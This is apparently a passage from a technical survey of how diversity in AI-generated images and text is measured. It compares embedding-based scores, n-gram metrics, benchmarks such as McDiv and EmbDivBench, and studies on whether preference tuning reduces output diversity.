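Comparisons with a large gap made up about 24% of the data. If agreement was 80% on those and 65% overall, it must have been about 60% on the rest. So when raters saw a modest difference, the Vendi Score was not much better than chance, whichever encoder was used. It was also poor at identifying sets that raters had called equally diverse.

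Inception did badly on the test sets but well on real models, probably because the two comparisons require different abilities. A real model that lacks diversity usually produces nearly identical pictures, and almost any encoder gives those similar vectors. The test sets included cases where only the animal or only the background changed, and an encoder has to separate the two to get those right.

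Rankings of whole models held up better than single comparisons. Imagen 3, Flux 1.1 and DALL-E 3 all scored significantly above Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 with Inception embeddings and with two versions of PaLI embeddings, and none of these embeddings reversed a significant result from the raters. But with ViT, Imagen 3 fell significantly behind at least one other model, even though ViT had done best on the test sets. Averaging over many concepts removes random errors, so a ranking can be right even when many of the comparisons behind it are wrong. Systematic errors remain after averaging because, for example, an encoder that gives too much weight to backgrounds will give higher scores to the model with the most varied backgrounds every time.

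### Why naming the attribute did not help the encoders

The encoders that also took text had no advantage, even though people were much more accurate when told the attribute. To find out why, Albuquerque and colleagues varied the question they gave to PaLI. They asked for the attribute of the object, the attribute alone, or the object alone, and used "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" as a control. The relevant questions did not consistently work better than the irrelevant ones. The researchers concluded that the embeddings were mostly visual and the text had little effect.

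With CLIP, simple arithmetic may be part of the explanation. Suppose one joins a text vector t and an image vector v, both of length 1, end to end. Every image in the set gets the same t, so the cosine similarity of images i and j becomes

(t · t + vᵢ · vⱼ) ÷ 2 = (1 + vᵢ · vⱼ) ÷ 2

Every distance is then half of what it was, whether t stands for "colour" or "Eiffel Tower", so mean pairwise distance would rank all sets as before. The text can help only if it changes which features of the image the vector encodes.

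Other systems can compare diversity in a single attribute. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to count the attribute's values in each set and then compare them, was more accurate on the test sets than the human annotators. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, TPIPS, to measure similarity in a named aspect. They showed people three images, named an aspect such as lighting or pose, and asked which image was the odd one out, collecting about a million answers. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. DreamSim, an existing measure trained on human judgements of overall similarity, agreed with people 50.5% of the time, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.4%. TPIPS came within 2.8 points of the human figure, but it still doesn't isolate an aspect completely. When asked about the number of objects,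 it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

Khanuja and colleagues used TPIPS to compare ways of getting more varied images from a model, and also scored the same sets with two general-purpose encoders. One method, CADS, adds noise to the model's internal version of the prompt, regardless of which aspect the user wants to vary. Their own method, T-DIG, has a language model write four versions of the prompt that differ in the requested aspect. The scores below are Vendi Scores for sets of four images, rescaled to run from 0 (all alike) to 1 (all distinct). Each cell gives CADS first and T-DIG second. The last column shows how often raters found T-DIG's set more varied in the requested aspect and at least as faithful to the prompt.

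| Image model | TPIPS, requested aspect | DINOv2 | DreamSim | Raters for T-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.293 / 0.367 | 0.502 / 0.524 | 0.540 / 0.443 | 80.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.284 / 0.357 | 0.516 / 0.537 | 0.520 / 0.473 | 60.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.298 / 0.362 | 0.524 / 0.470 | 0.560 / 0.470 | 64.3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.276 / 0.371 | 0.506 / 0.524 | 0.478 / 0.474 | 69.6% |

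T-DIG is ahead on all four models when diversity is measured with TPIPS, on three with DINOv2, and on none with DreamSim, although the last DreamSim result is almost a tie. The TPIPS result is weak evidence on its own, because Khanuja and colleagues trained T-DIG to raise that score. The human raters are better evidence, and their judgments matched TPIPS, but they judged only one aspect of the images. The CADS images could still differ more overall, as the DreamSim scores suggest, with much of the difference in things the user hadn't asked to change.

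### Variation from the prompt and variation from the model

The raters always compared images made from the same prompt. Many benchmarks instead use thousands of prompts with one image each, so a high score may reflect the variety of the prompts more than that of the model. Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, try to separate the two with CLIP, which places texts and images in one vector space. Let x be the embedding of an image and t the embedding of its prompt. They compute three matrices, each an average over all pairs:

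C_II = average of x xᵀ, C_IT = average of x tᵀ, C_TT = average of t tᵀ

For vectors of length 1, C_II has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the similarity matrix divided by n, so it yields the ordinary Vendi Score. They split it in two:

C_II = C_IT C_TT⁻¹ C_ITᵀ + (C_II − C_IT C_TT⁻¹ C_ITᵀ)

This is linear regression in matrix form. One finds the matrix Γ that best predicts each image embedding from its prompt embedding. The first term then describes the variation in the predictions Γt, which is due to the prompts. The term in brackets describes the variation in the remainders x − Γt, which Ospanov and colleagues attribute to the model. If the bracketed term has eigenvalues λⱼ and their sum is T, then

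Scendi Score = exp( Σ λⱼ log(T/λⱼ) )

Suppose a set contains four orthogonal images, equally common, so its Vendi Score is 4. If each image came from its own prompt, and the four prompt embeddings are linearly independent, the regression predicts every image perfectly. No residual remains, and the Scendi Score is exp(0) = 1. If all four came from a single prompt, the regression always predicts the average image. Three eigenvalues of 1/4 remain, T is 3/4, and the score is exp(¾ log 3) ≈ 2.28. The Scendi Score therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't count distinct images as the Vendi Score does.

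The choice of diversity score can reverse a ranking. Ospanov and colleagues made two sets of 200 cat-and-dog pictures with DALL-E 3. In one set, the prompts were similar, such as "cat and dog read a text", and the breeds varied. In the other, the prompts described many occasions but the breeds stayed the same. The Vendi Score was higher for the set with many occasions, while the Scendi Score was higher for the set with many breeds. The Vendi Score is a reasonable guide for putting together a picture collection, but the Scendi Score is more relevant to how much variety the model adds to a given prompt.

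A test on computer-drawn scenes of simple solids makes the mechanism clearer, because it pairs the same images with different prompts. As the number of different shapes in the collection rose from one to three, the Vendi Score rose from 5.93 to 9.46. The Scendi Score stayed between 2.94 and 2.96 when the prompts named the shapes, but rose from 2.53 to 3.70 when they used only the word "object".

These are constructed cases with known answers, and Ospanov and colleagues didn't check the score against raters. When they compared four real image models on 5,000 ordinary captions, the Scendi Score correlated with the Vendi Score, so reversals may be rare in normal use. The split also has CLIP's faults, though it can correct some. When the researchers wrote "cassette player" across photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the Vendi Score responded only weakly to the number of classes, because the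 CLIP embeddings largely encoded the words. After they removed the part of the embeddings predictable from a text about the overlay, the score rose quickly with the number of classes.

### Generated images against real ones

A model could vary its output for a given prompt and still produce less variety than the real world offers. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compare generated images with real ones that have the same class labels or captions. They build one similarity matrix for the conditions (the labels or captions) and another for pairs of condition and image, in which the similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their conditions times the similarity of their images. The conditional entropy is the difference between the two entropies:

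H(image | condition) = H(pairs) − H(conditions)

Its exponential is an effective number of images beyond what the conditions account for. For 20,000 ImageNet photographs with DINOv2 features, this number was 54.15. The generators DiT and LDM came fairly close, with 49.95 and 47.86, while ADM reached 22.47 and BigGAN 17.04. For captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it was 40.52. Four text-to-image models scored between 25.25 (PixArt-Σ) and 30.25 (SDXL).

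The gap depends on the sample. SDXL was 21% below the photographs with 10,000 captions and 25% below with 20,000. SDXL and PixArt-Σ also learned mostly from other image collections, so their results show a gap to real photographs with the same captions, not strictly to their training data. Photographs also vary in clutter, lighting and camera position. DINOv2 may register such differences even where users wouldn't miss them, but no raters checked this.

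Wu and Farnia found the same kind of gap in language models. It appeared with two text encoders and with word counts, though its size varied. They compared how texts in the training data continue after a few given words with how the model continues them. For the model OLMo, the effective number for its own continuations was 12% below that of the training data with one encoder and 20% below with the other, even when OLMo sampled from its full range of next words. When they instead counted words from fixed lists, OLMo's continuations mentioned an effective number of 41.9 countries, against 54.4 in the training texts.

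### Variety among people and places

The agreement figures from the rater study don't directly cover gender, age or ethnicity, because Albuquerque and colleagues excluded people from their prompts. The animals and backgrounds in their test sets still suggest what could go wrong with pictures of people. Suppose 90% of the distance between two embeddings depends on whether the backgrounds differ and 10% on whether the gender does. Eight pictures of male doctors in eight different settings would have a mean pairwise distance of 0.90. Four men and four women in four settings, with each setting used twice, would have a mean of 0.83, so the all-male set would score as more diverse.

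Those weights are invented, but background does affect real measurements. *DIMCIM* (2025) tests whether image models vary attributes such as the material of a table. It uses a vision-language model to estimate how likely an image is to show a given attribute. The paper reports that the background influenced these estimates when the image was checked against the full prompt, and that shortening the text to a phrase like "a metal dining table" reduced the problem.

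The closest evidence about people comes from Ospanov and colleagues, who generated pictures of doctors. The Scendi Score was lowest when every picture showed a senior man and rose as they mixed in women and other ages, so CLIP embeddings do capture age and gender. They then used only pictures of junior male doctors and changed only the prompts. The score was higher when the prompts specified age and gender than when they didn't, which the researchers attributed to remaining variation in details such as the background. A set of pictures showing only young male doctors could therefore still score high.

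Anyone measuring demographic variety would therefore do better to ask about gender or age by name, as the raters were asked about colour. Attribute labels can help, but assigning them may still depend on an image encoder. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural variety in image models, computes Vendi Scores from attributes such as country and continent. It gets these attributes by using an image encoder to match each generated image to the closest picture in a collection of cultural artefacts. If the encoder matches a dish or a garment to the wrong artefact, the image can be assigned the wrong country, and the diversity score will be wrong too.

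## Text sets whose diversity was fixed in advance

The image studies mostly checked diversity scores against people's judgements. A stricter check is fairly easy with text. Researchers write or select several sets of texts so that they know the order from least to most diverse before they compute any score. A metric that ranks the sets differently has failed for that kind of diversity.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, turned this into a general procedure. They pick one thing to vary, have a model or a person write sets of answers at different values of it, and correlate each metric with those values. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order and is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The three tasks were to write an ending for a four-sentence story, reply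 to a Reddit comment, and continue three words from a film script.

### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how often a language model picks less likely words. Tevet and Berant generated sets of ten answers at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Distinct-n, averaged over runs of one to five words, followed temperature most closely overall, with correlations of 0.76 for stories, 0.89 for replies and 0.91 for film lines. Paid raters scored the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and their scores had correlations of 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79 with temperature.

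Tevet and Berant took this to mean that temperature mostly changes the wording, not that counting n-grams works better than reading. In one of their stories, a man sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, the model's usual ending was "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "Several shells, the fire department came just in time", which adds many new n-grams but very little new content. Bad writing may also have affected the ratings. In pilot runs, people gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor quality, so the final instructions told them to ignore quality.

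A rank correlation also doesn't show how unevenly a score rises. For the Reddit replies, a score based on shared n-grams had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature but a linear correlation of only 0.60, because it was already high at low temperatures. The raters' scores had a linear correlation of 0.77 with temperature.

Sometimes the sampling setting is a poor measure of diversity. Tevet and Berant also varied k in top-k sampling, in which the model chooses among the k most likely next words. For story endings, no automatic metric had a correlation above 0.23 with the logarithm of k, probably more because k had little effect on the endings than because the metrics were poor.

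### One answer in five wordings

For the content test, Tevet and Berant had people write the sets. Each worker gave five answers to the same prompt, as different as possible in content and structure, then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times. The rephrasings formed a second set that varied in form but not in content. One prompt was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The first set included "Pretty much everything." and "Why do you even care?" The second set included "Not much." and "It was pretty dull." All five answers in the second set meant that nothing had happened.

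Texts that differ in content almost always differ in wording too, so an n-gram count can still detect part of the difference in content. To remove this signal, the researchers collected about 6,000 sets, the McDiv benchmark, sorted them by distinct-n, and split the sorted list into groups of 40. From each group they drew the same number of sets with high and low content diversity. In the roughly 3,000 sets that remained, the two kinds had almost the same distribution of distinct-n.

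The table shows correlations for stories, replies and film lines, in that order. The last column uses 200 of the matched sets for each task.

| Metric | Temperature | Content | Content, distinct-n matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.04 / −0.01 / 0.12 |
| Shared n-grams (cosine) | 0.71 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.59 / 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.38 |
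| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.60 / 0.75 |
| Raters | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.70 / 0.84 |

The content label has only two values, so even perfect separation would give a correlation of about 0.87 rather than 1. The raters' 0.85 on stories is therefore close to the maximum.

Distinct-n drops from best to nearly useless in the last column, but this isn't evidence against it, since the researchers selected those sets to make it fail. The other metrics are more informative. BERTScore, Sentence-BERT and the n-gram cosine all average similarity over all pairs, so they differ only in how they represent and compare the sentences. On the matched stories, the n-gram cosine had a correlation of 0.05 and Sentence-BERT 0.68. Using a neural network isn't enough to get a high correlation, since BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual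 words, did much worse than Sentence-BERT, which gives each sentence a single vector.

Sentence-BERT was still less accurate than the human raters. With the best possible cut-off, its scores classified 85%, 79% and 88% of the matched sets correctly, compared with 90%, 85% and 94% for the raters' scores.

A rerun in June 2026 found a flaw in how the low-content sets were made. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measure diversity without embeddings, by how hard an answer is for a language model to predict when it is given the other answers. They noticed that the paraphrased sets tend to repeat a specific, dramatic ending, which is harder to predict than a typical ending from a varied set. This puts a measure based on predictability at a disadvantage. Sentence-BERT is probably less affected, since the distance between two answers doesn't directly depend on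 how predictable either one is. On the film lines in McDiv, the predictability measure sorted 84.6% of sets correctly and Sentence-BERT 89.7%.

### Sets with some paraphrases

The content test compares one idea with five, which is about the easiest such comparison. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, built sets with intermediate levels of diversity. They used 1,497 inputs from CommonGen, a task in which a model must write a plausible sentence containing a few given words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". They had GPT-4-turbo write four sentences for each input (A, B, C and D), then replaced some of them with paraphrases of the others (A′ and A″ paraphrase A, and B′ paraphrases B). They also made bad sets in three ways: by shuffling all the words of every sentence, by shuffling only the nouns and pronouns, and by asking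 for grammatical nonsense.

The table gives average scores, and a higher score means more diversity in every column. All columns except bigram entropy are multiplied by 100. The last two columns use sentence embeddings. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour.

| Set | 1 − self-BLEU | Bigram entropy | Mean pairwise distance | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
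| A, B, C, D | 79.5 | 9.52 | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| A, A′, B, C | 73.4 | 9.42 | 22.0 | 12.4 |
| A, A′, B, B′ | 64.2 | 9.60 | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| A, A′, A″, B | 63.3 | 9.66 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Shuffled words | 96.8 | 10.23 | 27.6 | 21.3 |
| Shuffled nouns and pronouns | 89.1 | 9.82 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Nonsense | 81.0 | 9.12 | 42.0 | 35.2 |

On average, self-BLEU correctly scored sets with more paraphrases as less diverse. Bigram entropy was the only form metric that ended higher than it began. Self-BLEU is much less reliable for a single set. Zhang and colleagues show two sets of sentences about a couple walking a dog, one of which consists of near-identical paraphrases. The paraphrases scored higher on self-BLEU diversity (0.593 against 0.486) but lower on a Vendi Score computed from embeddings (1.92 against 2.69). In a sample of 200 sets, self-BLEU scores for the original and paraphrased versions overlapped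 heavily, while Chamfer distances separated them better.

Chamfer distance produced a different error. The sets A, A′, B, B′ and A, A′, A″, B both contain two underlying sentences, split two to two in the first and three to one in the second. The even split is more diverse, with an effective number of 2 compared with 1.75. Mean pairwise distance ranked the two sets correctly, but Chamfer distance reversed them. Every sentence in the evenly split set has a near-copy, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are short, whereas B has no near-copy in the other set, which raises that set's score. Both metrics used the same embeddings, so the error comes from the aggregation.

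Shuffling the words barely changed the embedding scores, although it raised self-BLEU diversity close to its maximum. Grammatical nonsense raised the embedding scores far more than shuffling did. An encoder places nonsensical sentences far apart, so a model that produced them could look very diverse.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse and counted how often each metric agreed. When they asked it to choose directly, it picked the second set 87% of the time, so they had it rate each set separately and compared the ratings. For fluent sets written by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time and the embedding-based Vendi Score 80.2%. For shuffled and nonsensical sets, self-BLEU agreed 27.6% of the time and the Vendi Score 81.1%. This second comparison is partly circular, because they had instructed GPT-4o not to count nonsense as real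 diversity. The comparison on fluent sets is fairer, and the gap between the metrics there is modest. GPT-4o itself agreed with five human annotators 80.6% of the time on a sample of fluent sets.

### Variety, balance and disparity

The two-to-two and three-to-one sets differ only in balance, meaning how evenly the items fill the categories. Andy Stirling distinguished balance from variety (the number of categories) and disparity (how different the categories are) in 2007, when he brought together definitions from ecology, economics and other fields.

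Estève and colleagues sorted existing measures by the aspect of diversity that each formula should capture, but didn't test them. Su and colleagues tested them with EmbDivBench, their benchmark of simulated vectors and Wikipedia texts. For each of the three aspects, it has a sequence of five datasets of 10,000 items in which only that aspect changes. The items are grouped into topics, and the topics into broader domains.

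| Aspect | What changes over the five datasets | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40, then 50 topics | Equal shares, 10 domains |
| Balance | From equal shares to one topic with half of all items | 50 topics, 10 domains |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40, then 50 domains | 50 topics, equal shares |

Fifty topics should lie further apart if they come from 50 domains than if they come from 10, because with 10 domains each topic has four others closely related to it.

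Su and colleagues built every sequence in two versions. In the simulated version, which contains no text, a program scatters domain centres through a 384-dimensional space, places topic centres around each of them at about a fifth of that spread, and draws items tightly around each topic centre. This version uses no encoder, so if a measure gets the order wrong, the error comes from its formula.

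The other version uses sentences from English Wikipedia. Domains such as "Humanities" contain topics such as "Anthropology". To spread the domains out, the researchers embedded the domain names and repeatedly picked the one furthest from those already chosen. They collected sentences of 100 to 300 characters, usually at most five per article, and encoded them with MiniLM, a small encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They made five random versions of each sequence.

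The 21 measures fall into four families:

- Eight are distance-based and combine pairwise distances directly. Mean pairwise distance and Chamfer distance are examples.
- Six are geometry-based and measure the shape of the cloud of points, such as how far items lie from the centres of their clusters (Cluster Inertia).
- Five are distribution-based, among them the Vendi Score.
- Two are graph-based. MST Dispersion is the total length of the shortest network of lines that links all the points. Graph Entropy measures how evenly each item's distances to all the other items are spread.

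Each measure's score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the five datasets and their true ranking, averaged over the five random versions. Swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so an average of 0.9 corresponds to about one such swap per version.

No measure met Su and colleagues' criterion for being specific to one aspect, which was to reach at least 0.9 on that aspect and stay between −0.2 and 0.2 on the other two. A user therefore can't tell from a higher score whether a corpus has more topics, more evenly filled topics or topics that lie further apart.

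On the simulated data, six measures, including mean pairwise distance, had correlations of at least 0.9 on all three aspects, with little variation between the random versions. No measure did so on Wikipedia sentences. Graph Entropy had the highest average there, at 0.88, followed by Cluster Inertia at 0.85 and Chamfer distance at 0.82, while the Vendi Score averaged 0.77. The average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell by about half. Disparity was the hardest aspect on both simulated data and text, and Log-Determinant's correlation on it fell from 1.00 on simulated data to 0.24 on text.

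### Why an average distance struggles here

The weakness of mean pairwise distance is probably due partly to how few pairs of sentences change as topics are added. In the variety sequence, two random sentences come from the same domain 10% of the time, however many topics there are. With 10 topics, those pairs also share a topic. With 50 topics, only 2% of all pairs do, so the increase affects just 8% of pairs, and moves them only from the same topic to neighbouring topics in the same domain.

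If the average distance is 0.80 within a topic and 0.85 between neighbouring topics, the mean rises by 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. This rise disappears if some of the added topics lie slightly closer to the other domains than the earlier ones did. The disparity sequence has the same problem, because again only 8% of the pairs change, this time from neighbouring topics to separate domains.

In the content test, by contrast, replacing five paraphrases with five unrelated answers changes all ten pairs at once. This is why mean pairwise distance can work well on Tevet and Berant's sets and badly on a large corpus. Su and colleagues advise against using it at all. That is good advice for comparing corpora with dozens of topics, but they didn't test small sets of answers to one prompt. Tevet and Berant's results suggest that it works adequately on such sets with a suitable encoder.

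Su and colleagues recommend MST Dispersion or Chamfer distance for variety, Graph Entropy for balance and MST Dispersion for disparity. They don't recommend Chamfer distance for balance, which is consistent with its error on the sets of paraphrases.

### The same sentences through other encoders

Su and colleagues then encoded the Wikipedia sentences with three other networks. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5 (e5-mistral-7b-instruct) represent meaning, like MiniLM, but are much larger. The third, Style Embedding, represents how a text is written, regardless of its subject.

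The measures could not capture semantic diversity when they used the style encoder. This is the benchmark's clearest case of an error caused by the encoder, because some of the same formulas had ordered the simulated data perfectly. The style encoder still works well for measuring style. It was the one encoder that showed a large difference between essays by people and essays by language models.

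People and models nearly tied on diversity of meaning in that comparison, but the result depended somewhat on the aggregation method. Mean pairwise distance was almost the same for both groups, while the Vendi Scores Su and colleagues computed from the same vectors were 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models.

They also tested four datasets of speech recordings. Each contained the same 327 sentences, read aloud by two, three, four or five speakers. With an encoder trained to recognize voices, the Vendi Score rose from 12.6 for two speakers to 26.5 for five. Any metric that used only the transcripts would have given all four datasets the same score.

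With all three encoders for meaning, disparity remained the hardest aspect to measure, no measure was perfect, and the graph-based measures did best on average, followed by the distribution-based ones. Results for individual measures varied more between encoders. Mean pairwise distance, for example, did reasonably well on variety and balance when it used Qwen3 vectors but poorly on both when it used MiniLM's. With E5, it measured balance well and variety badly. On disparity, Graph Entropy's correlation was 0.80 using MiniLM but only 0.50 using Qwen3, and it averaged 0.61 over the three encoders. MST Dispersion averaged 0.70, so Su and colleagues recommend it for disparity even though Graph Entropy did better in the main experiment.

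Most measures did better with Qwen3 than with MiniLM. One possible reason is that Su and colleagues had used Qwen3 to choose the domains and topics, so the sentences came from subjects whose names were far apart in Qwen3's embedding space. This can't fully explain the results, since a few measures, including Graph Entropy, did worse on disparity with Qwen3.

### Encoder errors and aggregation errors

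These experiments show where some of the errors come from. Convex Hull Volume, which reduces the vectors to two dimensions and measures the area they cover, was the worst measure on both simulated data and text, so its formula is a poor choice even before an encoder is involved. The failure with style vectors is an encoder error, as is the failure of n-gram cosine on Tevet and Berant's matched sets, if n-grams count as a very simple text encoding.

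The results for mean pairwise distance can't be attributed to the formula or the encoder alone. The formula produces only small differences between datasets, and the encoder determines whether those differences are large enough to detect above the noise. The drop from simulated data to text also has several possible causes, including mislabelled sentences and the uneven distribution of real embeddings in their space.

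Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, found a similar dependence when they reanalysed Tevet and Berant's temperature sets with five encoders. Their new measure, PLDiv, is closely related to MST Dispersion. Up to a constant factor, it is the sum of the squared lengths of the same connecting lines. PLDiv predicted temperature better than the Vendi Score and two other measures for every task and every encoder. It predicted the raters' diversity scores best on all three tasks only with the two Qwen3 encoders. Across all five encoders, it predicted those scores about as well as the Vendi Score on stories and film lines. The margins of error are wide because the raters had scored only 200 sets per task, but a study with a single encoder could easily have drawn too general a conclusion about which measure is best.

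### What the topic labels leave open

EmbDivBench uses the topic of a Wikipedia article as a stand-in for the meaning of each sentence in it. One author checked 750 sentences and found that 134 (17.9%) did not fit their topic. For example, a sentence about where Gerhard Fisher studied electronics counts as being about prisons, because Fisher invented a metal detector that prisons use. The check was lenient, since a sentence passed if a reader with the right background knowledge could connect it to the topic.

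Such errors would do little harm if they were equally common in all five datasets of a sequence. Su and colleagues found no significant trend in the error rate, but they could have missed one because only 50 sentences were checked in each dataset. In the variety sequence, the error rate was 12% with 10 topics and between 20% and 28% with more topics.

The domains are also an imperfect guide to distance. "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" belong to different domains, although most people would call them closely related. The benchmark tests only whether a measure ranks datasets in the right order, so it can't show how large a difference in score has to be for a reader to notice. It also covers only single English sentences, in datasets of one fixed size. The size matters especially for Graph Entropy, which grows with the number of items, so a larger corpus can score higher without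 being more diverse.

Topics are also too coarse for comparing texts on the same subject. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) score diversity by how well a set of texts covers the different kinds of text in a reference set. They first tested the score on topic labels. To test it on finer differences, they then generated several versions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, controlling how diverse the problems in each version were. The more diverse versions scored higher, and language models trained on them solved more of the held-out problems.

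## Whether preference tuning makes language models less diverse

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant in two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate example answers, and in preference tuning, they train it to give the kinds of answers people prefer when comparing alternatives. Many researchers think preference tuning makes models' answers less diverse. The evidence for this depends on how researchers represent the answers, and even more on whether they count bad answers.

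### The early result

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained versions of the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts. One version had only supervised fine-tuning. Another then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. In RLHF, a second network called a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of summaries, and the language model learns to write summaries that this network scores highly. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both versions and scored them with three metrics:

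- a version of distinct-n for runs of one to five words, corrected for the length of the text
- mean pairwise distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings
- an inference-based score from a network that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, where more contradictions and fewer implications mean more diversity

Among summaries of the same post, those from the RLHF model were much less diverse by the n-gram and embedding metrics, but the inference-based metric showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as similar logical diversity. However, two summaries of one post should rarely contradict each other, whichever model wrote them, so the inference-based metric may have had little to detect.

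They also took one summary of each post and compared these across posts. RLHF lowered diversity here too, but much less. They regard this as evidence of a mode collapse in which the model drifts towards one style whatever the input. To test whether the reward model was responsible, they used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised version. Measured by n-grams and embeddings, these picks were about as diverse across posts as ordinary summaries, or more diverse. The drop must therefore come from something about the reinforcement learning other than selecting by reward.

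When Kirk and colleagues strengthened RLHF's penalty for moving too far from the supervised version of the model, outputs for the same post became even less diverse. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve diversity because it keeps the model closer to the supervised version.

The evidence for this result is narrow. Kirk and colleagues ran initial tests on models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect the metrics were the problem, because the metrics suit outputs of about a sentence, and these answers were much longer, with RLHF lengthening them further. Summaries are also an awkward test of diversity, since two good summaries of the same post ought to be similar. If the supervised model sometimes summarized a post incorrectly, those mistakes would have raised its embedding diversity score. GPT-4, used in place of human judges,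 rated the RLHF summaries higher, but the diversity metrics included all summaries regardless of quality.

### Counting only the programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among useless outputs has little practical value. They propose measuring effective semantic diversity, which is the diversity among outputs that meet a quality standard. They start with computer programs because a machine can check them.

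They took 108 problems from programming contests and removed the goal from each. One task, for example, describes a list of tuples of four real numbers and asks for a function that "processes" it, so the model has to decide what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results on all test inputs, however different the code looks. The score is then

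effective semantic diversity = number of distinct valid programs ÷ number of all programs

The representation here is a label for what the program does. Even a program that returns its input unchanged is valid, and returning the whole number 3 and returning the decimal 3.0 count as different behaviours because the comparison includes data types.

Shypula and colleagues also computed a cosine-based diversity with CodeBERTScore, a network trained on code. The base model of the Llama 3.1 family looked the most diverse by that measure, although very few of its programs were valid. Broken programs probably raised the score, as grammatical nonsense did for sentences, since one may stop halfway, another may call a function that doesn't exist, and a third may be mostly prose. Embeddings from a different network, CodeLlama, also favoured the base model. Scores from a language model acting as judge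 mostly tracked the sampling temperature and didn't seem to reflect quality either. Changing the representation didn't solve the problem, because all three methods counted differences between broken programs as diversity.

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. A base model and a tuned model each write 100 programs. The base model writes 10 valid programs, all different. The tuned model writes 80 valid programs, which are 20 different programs repeated four times each. Suppose an encoder places two different valid programs 0.2 apart, copies of the same program 0 apart, and an invalid program 0.6 from everything else.

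| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, all programs | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Share of valid pairs that differ | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Distinct programs per valid program | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Distinct valid programs per 100 samples | 10 | 20 |

The base model does better on the first three measures, but 100 samples from the tuned model contain 20 different usable programs, twice as many as 100 samples from the base model. Taking more samples could reverse this. If the tuned model can write only those 20 programs while the base model keeps producing new ones at the same rate, the two are level at 200 samples, and at 1,000 the base model leads by 100 to 20. Shypula and colleagues tested 32 samples per task and call for research on whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner.

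### What tuning did to the programs

Shypula and colleagues compared models at different stages of training, mainly from the Tulu family, whose developers built on Llama models and released the intermediate versions. Some had gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and others through reinforcement learning. The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) relative to supervised fine-tuning, calculated as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

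| Measure, all programs | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.51 | +3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 | +2.49 |
| Structure of the code | −0.90 | −2.43 |
| N-grams | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Embeddings | −1.52 | −2.29 |

Preference tuning lowered every diversity measure that ignores quality but raised effective semantic diversity. The increase was significant only for reinforcement learning, so for DPO it is safer to conclude that it did not measurably reduce effective semantic diversity. Compared with the base models, supervised fine-tuning and both kinds of preference tuning raised effective semantic diversity.

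### The same test on stories

Nobody can run a story to see whether it works, so Shypula and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge the answers to 100 creative-writing prompts. It rated the quality of each story and how much pairs of stories overlapped in concept and theme, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The diversity of a pair is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

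Two mediocre stories, each with quality 0.6 and with a similarity of 0.4 to each other, score 0.6 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.22. Two good stories, each with quality 0.9 and with a similarity of 0.7, score 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.24. The good stories are much more alike but count as slightly more diverse.

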